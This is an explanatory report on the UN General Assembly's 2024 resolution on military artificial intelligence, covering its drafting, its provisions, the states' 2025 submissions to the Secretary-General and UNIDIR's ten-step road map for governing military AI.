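# The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain

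## How the resolution came about and what it says, 2023 to 2024

The United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), on 24 December 2024. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea (South Korea) proposed it. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, calls it the Assembly's first resolution on this topic. Earlier Assembly texts had dealt with peaceful uses of AI or with autonomous weapons alone. The resolution created no binding rules for states. Its main practical effect was to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views on military AI and report back within a year.

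### From committee to plenary

The Assembly sends disarmament drafts first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and in which every member state has a vote. The committee meets in the autumn. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024) lists three phases of its work: a general debate, thematic discussions and then action on the drafts. A draft that the committee approves goes to the plenary as a recommendation, and the same states vote on it again.

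The General Assembly's plenary usually acts on all the First Committee's drafts together. On 2 December 2024 it adopted 72 of them, as the United Nations reported in *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, but it postponed five others because they would cost money and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, had to examine them first. The draft on military AI was one of the five, so the plenary did not vote on it until 24 December. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2024).

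The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations to states on disarmament, but not legislate for them. A government that votes for such a resolution and then ignores it breaks no law by doing so, though it may break whatever law the resolution restates. Within the UN, the Assembly controls the budget and its own agenda, and the Secretary-General has to carry out the tasks it assigns. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions can, in some circumstances, help to show that a customary rule exists. This is one reason diplomats argue over the wording of sentences that begin with "affirms".

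### Why the UN had talked about one kind of weapon

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates the intergovernmental debate on autonomous weapons to 2013. The debate took place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of weapon, and this choice of forum largely determined its subject. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017, and its mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have not agreed on a definition of LAWS, but most describe them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that recommends a target to an officer falls outside the mandate.

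Widening that mandate would have been hard, because the group works by consensus, so any one party can block a change. Even removing the word "lethal" has proved difficult. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in the next yearbook's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping it in the 2025 talks, pointing out that it is in the group's mandate and title.

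Militaries were also using AI for much besides lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Palayer and Bruun describe a shift from 2023 onwards towards decision-support systems, software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action to a human who decides. They link the urgency to reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. UN discussions had mostly been about LAWS, though the Security Council held a meeting on AI in July 2023, and two disarmament bodies, the Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament, had taken up emerging technologies. The General Assembly had adopted nothing on military AI as a whole.

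### The Hague, the Political Declaration and Seoul

The broader discussion started outside the UN, with a demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament called on the government to work towards one, and Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to that motion. The Netherlands hosted the summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Dutch government's announcement, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The hosts announced a Global Commission to work out how militaries could develop and use AI responsibly.

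The outcome was a 25-point statement, not a treaty. The Government of the Netherlands published it as *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). Its supporters admit in point 3 that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do across the military domain. They pledge to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, and they ask for human oversight while conceding that humans have limited time and capacity to exercise it. They also warn that militaries may fall behind if they adopt AI late and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it before testing it properly.

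Counts of the supporters differ. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), gives 57 states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Dutch News gave 60, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gave "more than 60". The GCSP figure is probably better because it is exact and dates from a month after the event. Reuters also reported that academics and human rights experts had pointed out that the statement had no legal force, and that China signed it but recommended working through the UN.

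At the same summit the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It contains a working definition of AI, which resolution 79/239 lacks, and calls for human accountability. The text, as reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, says that militaries should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control" and that governments should take measures at the relevant stages of a system's life cycle. Few states joined at first. Palayer and Bruun explain that the original version had a provision on AI in nuclear command and control, which some governments read as legitimising nuclear weapons. The United States removed the provision and presented a revised version in November 2023. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible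 AI measures for global militaries*, reported that 47 states had endorsed the Declaration that month, and 58 had done so by the end of 2024. The endorsers met in Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, so the Declaration has had more practical follow-up than one might expect of a political statement.

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts, and ended with the Blueprint for Action. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), counted 61 supporting states at the close, while Palayer and Bruun count 63. China did not support the document this time, according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. India and Israel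 did not support it either, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 points and is more specific than the Call to Action. Point 4 lists the applications that may deserve most attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber, electronic and information operations. Point 5 calls for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Point 9 rules out transferring responsibility to machines and calls for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces.

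### The draft of October 2024

On 16 October, five weeks after Seoul, 22 states tabled their draft, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (UN General Assembly, 2024), which has the document number A/C.1/79/L.43. The sponsors included all five Seoul hosts and the United States, which voted against the follow-up resolution a year later. Another 43 states joined afterwards, among them Japan, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, bringing the total to 65 (UN General Assembly, catalogue entry for the draft, 2024). In committee, the Dutch representative asked for an approach that included as many positions as possible, and the Korean representative said their two countries wanted to bring many others into the dialogue (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

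Much of the draft's language came from the Seoul Blueprint. The Blueprint's phrase about measures "that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force" reappears with only a change of spelling. Most of its list of dangers (an arms race, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict) reappears too. Palayer and Bruun point out that the resolution does not mention weapons of mass destruction. It also omits the Blueprint's requirement that systems be explainable, its rule that responsibility can never pass to a machine, and its list of high-impact applications. A larger and less like-minded group of states might have divided over any of these points, which suggests that the drafters were being cautious, but no published record shows why the sponsors left them out.

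The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), has the same wording as the draft in every paragraph. The committee voted separately on 13 of the 27 paragraphs and kept all of them, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024). The plenary did the same. Any bargaining that changed the wording must therefore have happened before 16 October.

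### What the preamble contains

A UN resolution is written as one long sentence with the General Assembly as its subject. The preambular paragraphs give the background and open with words such as "mindful" or "recognizing". The numbered operative paragraphs state what the Assembly does. Resolution 79/239 has 18 preambular paragraphs and nine operative ones, and its definitions and limits are all in the preamble.

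The first preambular paragraph, which operative paragraph 1 repeats with small changes, states that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. This includes the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict). The qualifier makes the sentence almost circular and leaves open which stages of a system's life any rule actually covers. Some early stages clearly fall under existing rules. States party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, must review the legality of a new weapon while they are still developing or acquiring it. It is much harder to name a rule of humanitarian law on how a contractor labels training data. Governments that disagree about whether the law covers such work can still all vote for paragraph 1.

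Under the second paragraph, "responsible application" for the purpose of the resolution "includes" AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that militaries use in compliance with international law. The word "includes" leaves the list open, and the resolution does not define any of the five adjectives. A court could test only the requirement to comply with international law. The Blueprint used six sub-paragraphs for roughly the same idea and gave some indication of what each would require of a military.

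The third paragraph divides the life cycle into eleven stages: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Sale and procurement are notable because they bring in transactions between companies and defence ministries as well as what soldiers do. The paragraph ends with the statement that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The fourth paragraph lists what militaries are putting AI into, including weapons of every kind and "systems that support military operations".

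The next several paragraphs describe hopes and fears about military AI. It might help armies comply with humanitarian law and protect civilians. It might also start an arms race or spread to non-state groups, and biased data could have consequences related to gender, race or age.

The resolution mentions human control once, in the ninth paragraph of the preamble, and not in any of its nine operative paragraphs. The Assembly is "mindful" that states need to put safeguards in place, including measures that "relate to human judgment and control over the use of force", consistent with their obligations under applicable law. This wording is loose enough to cover both a rule that gives an analyst an hour to examine each proposed target and one that lets the analyst approve fifty with a click. It covers only the use of force, so it does not apply to AI in logistics or, on a strict reading, in intelligence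 work that feeds a later strike. By naming both judgment and control, the text avoids a dispute familiar from the LAWS talks, where, as Bruun and colleagues describe, some states hold that humanitarian law requires "meaningful human control" and others that the human involvement it requires depends on the context.

The remaining paragraphs deal with developing countries' access to knowledge and with other forums. In the seventeenth, the Assembly calls the need to address lethal autonomous weapons systems "urgent", praises the Group of Governmental Experts, and asks that the Group's work and the wider discussion complement each other.

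### The nine operative paragraphs

The verb at the head of each paragraph shows how much the Assembly was asking, and of whom.

| Verb | Paragraph | Addressed to | Content | Duty to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms | 1 | No one in particular | International law applies to matters it governs across the life cycle of military AI | No new duty |
| Encourages | 2 | States | Pursue national, regional and global efforts on opportunities and challenges | No |
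| Encourages | 3 | States | Keep assessing the implications for peace and security, including through multilateral dialogue | No |
| Encourages | 4 | UN Secretariat and other UN bodies | Share knowledge, for example through a series of exchanges, with voluntary funding | No |
| Encourages | 5 | States | Convene exchanges on responsible application, inside the UN as well, with companies, academics and civil society | No |
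| Resolves, calls upon | 6 | States | Bridge divides between countries; help developing countries on a voluntary basis | No |
| Requests | 7 | Secretary-General | Seek states' views and submit a report that summarises them and catalogues normative proposals | Yes |
| Requests | 8 | Secretary-General | Invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and annex them | Yes |
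| Decides | 9 | The Assembly itself | Put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session | Yes |

Paragraph 6 has the most ambitious verb of the nine paragraphs, "resolves", but makes the cooperation voluntary. Paragraph 7 requires the Secretary-General to ask for views, but states don't have to answer. The resolution therefore obliged only the Secretary-General and, in a formal sense, the Assembly to act.

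In the UN General Assembly's *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.43* (2024), the Secretary-General identified paragraphs 7 and 8 as the source of new work and put the cost at $143,800 for handling one document of about 50,000 words in the UN's six official languages. A further $17,300 in staff assessment, an internal levy on salaries, came back as income. The exchanges in paragraph 4 and the help for developing countries in paragraph 6 added no cost.

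### What falls inside the resolution

The resolution covers lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), although a phrase in paragraph 7 has caused confusion about this. The fourth preambular paragraph names weapons expressly, and operative paragraph 1 applies to every military system that uses AI. In paragraph 7, the Assembly asked for views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", but that focus applies only to the report, and governments were still free to write about LAWS in their submissions. No delegation asked for a separate vote on the third or fourth preambular paragraph, which suggests that scope was not what divided states.

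The resolution clearly covers decision-support systems that propose targets, because they support military operations. These systems also fall clearly within the report's intended scope. They are not autonomous weapons as usually described, because a human makes the final decision.

Operative paragraph 1 also applies to a munition that selects its own target, as a weapon, provided that it uses AI (a simple sensor and a fixed rule might be enough without it). The report was to concentrate on other things, and the preamble points to the Group of Governmental Experts as the place to deal with such a weapon. But states could disagree about whether a munition that attacks only radar installations lay inside the report's focus, because they disagree about whether the word "lethal" covers weapons meant to destroy objects.

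The resolution does not cover civilian chatbots, even those that create a security risk. Palayer and Bruun, for instance, discuss the danger that civilian AI could help someone obtain knowledge about chemical weapons. The Blueprint had addressed the use of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, but the resolution has no such clause and excludes the civilian domain, so it leaves that problem to other UN processes.

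The hard case is a commercial model adapted for military planning. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model for the public, and a defence ministry then buys access and has it adjusted to compare courses of action for a headquarters. The finished planning tool is plainly a system that supports military operations, and its sale, procurement, testing and use are all on the list of stages. It is less clear whether the original training is covered, because it took place before the model had any military customer.

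The resolution can be read in two ways. On the wider reading, it covers the "whole life cycle" of any capability that ends up in military use, including the training of the original model, because that cycle begins at pre-design. A practical argument for this reading is that any bias in the data, one of the preamble's stated concerns, probably entered at that stage. On the narrower reading, the company was working in the civilian domain when it trained the model, and the resolution applies to the product only from the point at which someone sells, buys or adapts it for a military purpose. The narrower reading seems better because it gives effect to both halves of the third preambular paragraph, whereas the wider one would include most large commercial models and leave the exclusion with little effect. The narrower reading is still awkward if the company later updates the underlying model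 for all its customers, because the headquarters then receives a planning tool that was changed in the civilian domain.

The Dutch and Korean sponsors knew that civilian and military AI overlap. Point 17 of the Call to Action, from the summit they had organised together, says that AI develops "primarily in the civil domain", and point 10 asks for controls on data, including training data, from the early design phase. Yet the resolution they sponsored excludes the civilian domain and defines neither "civilian" nor "military". The missing definitions do little immediate harm because the resolution is not binding, but a negotiator who wanted to turn its language into rules for suppliers would first have to define both terms.

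## What states told the Secretary-General in 2025

Resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to gather views on military AI and report on them. On 12 February 2025 the Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a diplomatic note to all member and observer states requesting their views, and wrote separately to international organisations, campaign groups, scientists and companies. The deadline for replies was 11 April. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), document A/80/78, is dated 5 June and has 151 pages, most of them replies.

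Thirty-one states and the European Union replied by the 11 April deadline. Another 18 replies came from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Red Cross, twelve civil society bodies, three research bodies (one of them UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute) and Microsoft, for a total of 50. Almost half the states are European, and Egypt is the only African one. Every permanent member of the Security Council replied except the United States, which may have replied after the deadline. The Office promised to post late replies on its website.

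More than 70 states had answered a similar request on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) a year earlier. The drop does not necessarily mean governments cared less about the wider subject. They had discussed LAWS for a decade and had papers to draw on, whereas El Salvador wrote in 2025 that Latin American and Caribbean countries still needed to develop national positions on military AI. The European Union's reply also covered 18 members that did not send their own.

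### Who said what

Guterres summarised the states' views without naming any government. He attributed opinions to "several States" or "some States", and often wrote only that "the view was expressed", so readers cannot tell how many states held each view. He wrote, for example, that "several States" opposed norms of responsible use because the concept lacked consensus. In the annexed replies, only Russia and Iran reject the concept outright, while Mexico has a narrower reservation. The advice not to seek absolute military advantage through AI came from China, and the warning against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms" came from Egypt.

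China's own English version of its submission, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), proposes a testing system "based on AI risk levels". The UN's translation in the annex lacks those words. They make China's position a little closer to Austria's. Austria thought the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act might be useful for military systems, even though the Act exempts them.

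### Benefits and dangers

Governments largely agreed on what militaries can gain from AI. Most mentioned intelligence analysis, support for commanders' decisions, logistics or cyberdefence. A few described actual projects. France's Oreille d'or system sifts large volumes of acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the useful signals, and South Korea is testing a "smart camp" with its peacekeepers in South Sudan. Austria expected AI to make breaches of arms control agreements harder to hide, because software can pick out tanks, missiles and troop movements in satellite images.

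India, Israel, Russia, the Netherlands and South Korea said that AI could improve compliance with international humanitarian law. The Netherlands argued that pattern recognition can give a commander a fuller picture of where civilians are, and that the data can later help investigators establish who caused harm. Russia called it "commonly known" that AI-based weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. None of these governments supported the claim with results from real operations.

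Many of the dangers come from the same properties as the benefits. The Netherlands named speed and scale as the main military advantages, but warned that conflicts may become more intense and lethal when systems find possible targets faster than people can. The United Kingdom expected decision times to shrink so far that forces might have to respond at machine speed, without understanding how a system reached its output. Pakistan was most worried about nuclear crises. It argued that AI-assisted surveillance could give a state false confidence that it could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike.

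Switzerland and Norway each raised a less common warning. Switzerland warned that designers could build a permissive reading of the law into software, such as a broad definition of a lawful target or a high threshold for acceptable civilian harm. Using such software at scale could gradually weaken the protection the law gives to civilians. Norway was concerned about dependence on commercial suppliers, including the loss of control over updates.

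### Whether states need new law

The real disagreements were about what to do. The table sets out the positions of ten governments in the spring of 2025.

| State | New binding law | Human role | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | For autonomous weapons; agreed norms for other uses | Human agency when using decision-support systems | Existing forums, in parallel |
| China | Not requested; governance based on broad consensus | Weapons under human control | UN |
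| India | "Appropriate" regulation of uses, not of the technology | Human judgement and oversight | None named |
| Iran | Yes | Not discussed | UN, by consensus |
| Israel | Not requested; incremental approach | Responsible human chain of command | None named |
| Netherlands | Not requested; flexible safeguards | Judgement and control suited to the context | None named |
| Pakistan | For LAWS; negotiated measures on nuclear risks | Human control, above all over nuclear weapons | Several UN bodies, each with its own task |
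| Republic of Korea | Premature | Appropriate human involvement | UN bodies alongside the summits |
| Russia | No | Human control in forms each state chooses | Group of Governmental Experts and Disarmament Commission |
| United Kingdom | Not requested; practical measures, including arms control agreements | Involvement suited to the context | UN discussions alongside existing initiatives |

Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions or for adapting humanitarian law. It argued that existing law applies fully to AI-based weapons, and that a high level of automation makes current systems accurate enough to comply with it. Iran, by contrast, thought it too early to assert that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to AI, which puts it at odds with the resolution's first operative paragraph. Iran thought the law might have to change, and wanted this done through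 binding arrangements between states, not political declarations.

South Korea argued that states could not sensibly write binding rules before they shared an understanding of what responsible AI is, and that too much talk of risk could stifle innovation. El Salvador also wanted to begin with responsible behaviour, but its reason was that technology was developing faster than treaty law. It said states should agree on conduct first and build legal commitments on it later. Lithuania feared that restrictions would hold back careful states while irresponsible ones ignored them. A treaty could meet Lithuania's objection only if the leading military powers joined it and could check each other's compliance. No government explained how an inspector would find out what another army's software does.

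Some of the apparent disagreement among states arose because they were discussing different systems. Austria wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons but expected existing forums to produce norms and standards for other military AI. Pakistan wanted a binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems, practical guidelines for other military AI, and separate negotiations on nuclear risks. Those negotiations could cover a commitment not to replace human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems. India wanted any regulation to focus on uses of AI because it did not want rules on the technology itself to limit developing countries' access.

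### Human control and the word "responsible"

Hardly any states disputed that people must remain responsible for what military AI does, but they disagreed over the phrase "meaningful human control". Mexico, Norway and Peru treated such control as a requirement. Indonesia also supported it but said states still had to agree on what "meaningful" entails in practice.

The Netherlands argued that more human control does not ensure more responsible AI. It said the amount a system needs depends on factors such as the operational setting, how people interact with the system, and whether it must work on its own in hostile surroundings. The United Kingdom made a similar argument. Russia rejected both the strict phrase and the flexible one, saying that such terms generally have no legal bearing and only politicise discussion. Yet it called human control an important limitation and listed ways to exercise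 it, including limits on the types of target and on where and for how long a system operates. This list is more concrete than what Indonesia or Peru wrote, but it has a large gap. Russia would let "a human operator or an upper-level control system" intervene, so on a literal reading one machine could supervise another.

The wording matters because states disagreed about the law in that year's Geneva talks on LAWS. According to Bruun and colleagues, Austria and Pakistan maintained that humanitarian law already implies human control and judgement, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance, not existing legal requirements. If Austria and Pakistan are right, a military that uses such weapons without that control is already breaking the law, and a new treaty would only state that duty explicitly.

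Iran called "responsible application", the resolution's central term, too abstract and open to politicised use. Russia attributed the concept to Western countries and said that its criteria were unknown to international law. Mexico raised a narrower concern, that calling a use responsible should not imply acceptance of autonomous, AI-enabled military capabilities, and said that responsibility had to be tied to legality and accountability. Some other non-Western states used the language of responsibility themselves. China asked major powers to be "prudent and responsible", India declared itself committed to responsible use, and Pakistan proposed that the UN draft guidelines on it.

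Iran suggested "peaceful application" as a replacement. It accepted that armed forces can use AI peacefully, which would presumably cover logistics or medical care, but a system that proposes air strike targets would be hard to fit under the term. The wording would therefore either leave the most dangerous systems out of the discussion or amount to a demand that militaries give them up.

### Which forum, and whether to include autonomous weapons

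Russia preferred to discuss military AI in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, with the Disarmament Commission, a UN body open to all member states, taking up matters that no other forum covers. It argued that the Group balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests, decides by consensus and already looks at military AI beyond these weapons. Egypt, responding to a similar proposal, said the Group lacks universal membership, has no mandate for so wide a subject and has produced no tangible results. It wanted a single new UN process. Singapore said it would look favourably on an open-ended working group, in which every UN member state can take part.

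Pakistan proposed dividing the work among four existing bodies. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, would take the nuclear questions, and the Disarmament Commission would write guidelines on building confidence between states. The First Committee would receive regular reports from the Secretary-General on new military capabilities, and the Group of Governmental Experts would continue its work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Pakistan did not rule out a working group but preferred existing bodies for now. The plan gives each body a task it might manage, but the Conference and the Group can act only by consensus, so one government could still hold up the nuclear measures or a protocol on LAWS.

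Decision rules explain much of this argument. Russia can block a text in a consensus body but can be outvoted in the General Assembly. Iran also insisted on consensus, to protect the sovereignty of member states. France too wanted rules that would ensure consensus, arguing that the states that develop and use these systems have to take part.

The Assembly had asked for views mainly on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and several governments resisted the separation. Egypt called LAWS the most pressing threat from military AI and said no meaningful discussion could overlook them. Mexico wanted them to be an integral part of the talks to avoid fragmenting the debate. Austria favours a treaty on LAWS but commented on them only briefly and referred to the work under way elsewhere. The Netherlands regarded the two discussions as complementary, and the United Kingdom welcomed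 the chance to look beyond LAWS. Keeping the discussions apart protects the Geneva talks on LAWS from a competing forum, but also makes it harder to deal with software that finds targets for both human operators and autonomous weapons.

Governments also used the word "fragmentation" about the REAIM summits. Russia called these meetings non-inclusive and divisive and refused to accept their documents as a basis for further work. Egypt, also worried about competing processes, wanted to bring the various initiatives under the UN. Pakistan saw some value in them but said they lack universal participation and formal legitimacy. South Korea, which co-founded the summits, described them as an incubator for expertise and dialogue that supports the UN's work. Israel did not mention the summits, but it had recently endorsed the US-led Political Declaration and drew most of its proposed measures from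 that text.

Russia and Egypt both objected to fragmentation, Russia to argue for keeping the subject in existing forums and Egypt to argue for creating a new one. The objection alone therefore gives each proposal less support than its sponsor wanted.

### Targeting software in the other submissions

Campaign groups and researchers were far more specific than most governments about decision-support systems that suggest targets. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, named Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. These tools count as decision support because a person technically has to approve each target. Ploughshares objected that outsiders do not know how often operators reject a recommendation or whether those operators understand how the software produced it. Israel's reply did not discuss Gaza or any particular system. The groups relied largely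 on press investigations and Human Rights Watch research, so their submissions add more argument than new evidence about these tools.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained how human approval can become a formality. Under pressure, people tend to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. The ICRC calls an officer who attacks based on that output alone a "human rubber stamp". Humanitarian law requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to judge whether it is lawful, using all the information reasonably available to them, and they cannot delegate that judgement to software.

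The ICRC also said that opponents in war change their behaviour and deceive each other, so data that fitted the situation before a conflict may soon stop doing so, and a model may need new tests or retraining. It did not want to prohibit decision-support systems, which it thought could help protect civilians if armed forces designed them for that purpose. It recommended testing, legal review, limits on use, training and reviews after an operation. But it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and on those that target people.

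The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, traced the problem to the training data. Before a system can find targets, someone has to label people as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group, and those categories are often vague. More computing power does not correct bad labels. The committee also doubted that producing targets faster leads to military success, and called the argument for speed circular, since each side automates because the other does.

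AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, warned that human approval could become "box-checking" even while people officially remained in charge. It asked the First Committee to centre its debate on decision-support systems and urged states to record problematic practices as well as good ones. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, noted that a military could connect a system that lists targets to a platform that strikes them, which would turn decision support into an autonomous weapon. The two kinds of system are therefore more closely related than the UN's separate handling of them suggests.

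These bodies disagreed on a remedy. The ICRC would allow carefully limited use of military AI, whereas the International Humanitarian Law and Youth Initiative called for a global ban. The African Commission asked that governance also cover the mining of the cobalt, lithium and rare earths that the technology depends on.

### The Secretary-General's own conclusions

Guterres gave his own views only in the last twelve paragraphs of the report. He accepted that AI can make operations more accurate and identified human responsibility and accountability as the main challenge. He wrote that machines with the power and discretion to kill people were "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also encouraged states to consider regional and subregional measures to build confidence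 in one another.

Guterres went slightly further than the Assembly had on international law. He described the Assembly's affirmation of that law as an important baseline and left out the qualifier "matters governed by it", though he added that important questions about how the law applies remained open.

The resolution excludes the civilian domain, but the Secretary-General also addressed civilian technology. He called the possible integration of civilian AI into military use "a growing cause for concern", because developers can easily repurpose the technology, which makes oversight and accountability harder. He asked states to examine the blurred line between civilian and military AI. Some had already done so. Japan, for example, wrote that distinguishing civilian technologies from those for security purposes had become extremely difficult in practice.

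Guterres's main recommendation was that the Assembly take concrete steps, at the session beginning that autumn, towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. This was closer to what Egypt and Singapore had asked for than to Russia's position, and it went beyond Pakistan's preference for existing bodies. He did not propose a treaty on military AI as a whole. He left states to decide what form the process should take, whether it should cover lethal autonomous weapons systems, and whether it should make decisions by vote or by consensus.

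## UNIDIR's research on governing military AI, 2025 to 2026

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva. It publishes studies, runs courses and brings officials together with companies and academics. It has no vote in any UN body and cannot bind a government. Each of its publications carries a notice that the views are those of the individual authors, so they do not commit the institute.

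UNIDIR describes itself as "voluntarily funded". In 2025 its Security and Technology Programme, which does most of its work on AI, had the support of Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and Microsoft, according to UNIDIR's July report. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had proposed resolution 79/239, were therefore also paying for research on how to follow it up, as was Microsoft, which sells software to armed forces. This funding is relevant where UNIDIR's advice matches what the sponsors already wanted, though it does not discredit the research.

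### The briefing note and the submission

When the Secretary-General asked for views in February 2025, some governments had no national position on military AI. To help them write one, UNIDIR published *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025), a guide with background on the subject, points to consider and a reading list.

UNIDIR's later work cites the note for several of these points. Countries draw the limits of the "military domain" differently. AI might combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to help a commander judge whether a strike would cause excessive civilian harm, and might suggest a less dangerous tactic. Armed forces also need to manage a system throughout its life, with strict rules for disposing of it. UNIDIR hoped the note would lead to replies from a representative range of regions, but the replies that arrived in time came disproportionately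 from Europe.

UNIDIR submitted its views on 11 April, the deadline. The United Nations printed a summary of about four pages, with a table of recommendations, near the end of the annex to A/80/78. It also put a full-length version online, with the same title and chapters as the report UNIDIR published in July. UNIDIR must therefore have written most of that report before it could read the governments' replies.

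Guterres summarised only what states had written, so UNIDIR's proposals appear only in the annex. His main recommendation, a dedicated process on military AI, resembles UNIDIR's first step, but Egypt and Singapore had asked for something similar, so the resemblance is weak evidence that UNIDIR influenced him.

### What the road map covers

In the July report, subtitled *An Evidence-Based Road Map for Future Policy Action*, UNIDIR addresses what "military" means, a question the resolution left open. In some countries soldiers guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver medical supplies, while in others they do little besides prepare for and fight wars. UNIDIR sorts military operations into armed conflict, other operations that require force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief.

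UNIDIR wants international talks to accommodate these differences rather than settle them. This is sensible for a discussion but would make a rule awkward to apply. Face-recognition software at a border post is a military system if the army runs the post and a civilian one if the police do. Resolution 79/239 excludes the civilian domain, so two countries could buy the same software and the resolution would cover only one country's use of it.

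Most of the military uses of AI UNIDIR describes are not weapons. Software can compare battle plans within limits people set, or search satellite images and radio traffic for threats. Armed forces also use AI to keep uncrewed vehicles working when communications fail, to predict when equipment needs servicing, to simulate opponents in training, and to help with recruitment and purchasing. UNIDIR includes office software because an army depends on it to mobilise, which also makes it a target.

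UNIDIR divides the risks of military AI into technological, security and legal risks, and includes policy and ethics in the legal category. On the technological side, a system may treat armed civilians as a threat because its training data came from places where civilians do not carry guns. The security risks arise between opponents, whose automated systems could react to each other in microseconds and escalate a crisis before commanders can intervene. Fear of falling behind could also lead armies to cut testing short. The central legal problem is who is responsible for an unlawful attack after a decision-support system misclassifies an object. International law mainly addresses states and individuals, so a supplier's liability might have to come from contract law or from its duties under human rights frameworks. One fault can create all three kinds of risk, for example when biased data leads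 to an unlawful strike that sets off an escalation.

### The ten steps

UNIDIR addresses one step to UN members together, two to regional bodies, and seven to governments and their armed forces.

| Step | Who would have to act | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish a UN process on military AI | UN member states | Partly done: informal exchanges in June 2026; committee approval of a structured dialogue in October |
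| 2. Use regional organisations to discuss military AI and agree local measures | Regional bodies and groups of states | UNIDIR published the results of regional consultations in February 2026 |
| 3. Start dialogues between regions | Regional organisations in partnership | UNIDIR opened a forum to participants worldwide, but regional organisations do not run it |
| 4. Write and carry out a national strategy on AI in defence | Governments | UNIDIR promised guidance in June 2026 |
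| 5. Set up oversight bodies and review processes | Governments | Unclear |
| 6. Adopt transparency and accountability measures | Governments and defence organisations | Unclear |
| 7. Improve the quality and governance of data | Defence organisations and national regulators | Unclear |
| 8. Manage each system over its whole life cycle | Defence organisations and contractors | UNIDIR is developing voluntary guidelines for companies |
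| 9. Train personnel | Defence organisations, with companies and educational institutions | UNIDIR made training one of its new Centre's tasks |
| 10. Revise doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement | Defence organisations and military leaders | Unclear |

UNIDIR set no deadlines for these steps and assigned nobody to monitor them. Steps marked "Unclear" may have been taken, but armed forces seldom publish the internal rules that would show this. In several other rows, UNIDIR has done preparatory work but the governments or organisations responsible have yet to act.

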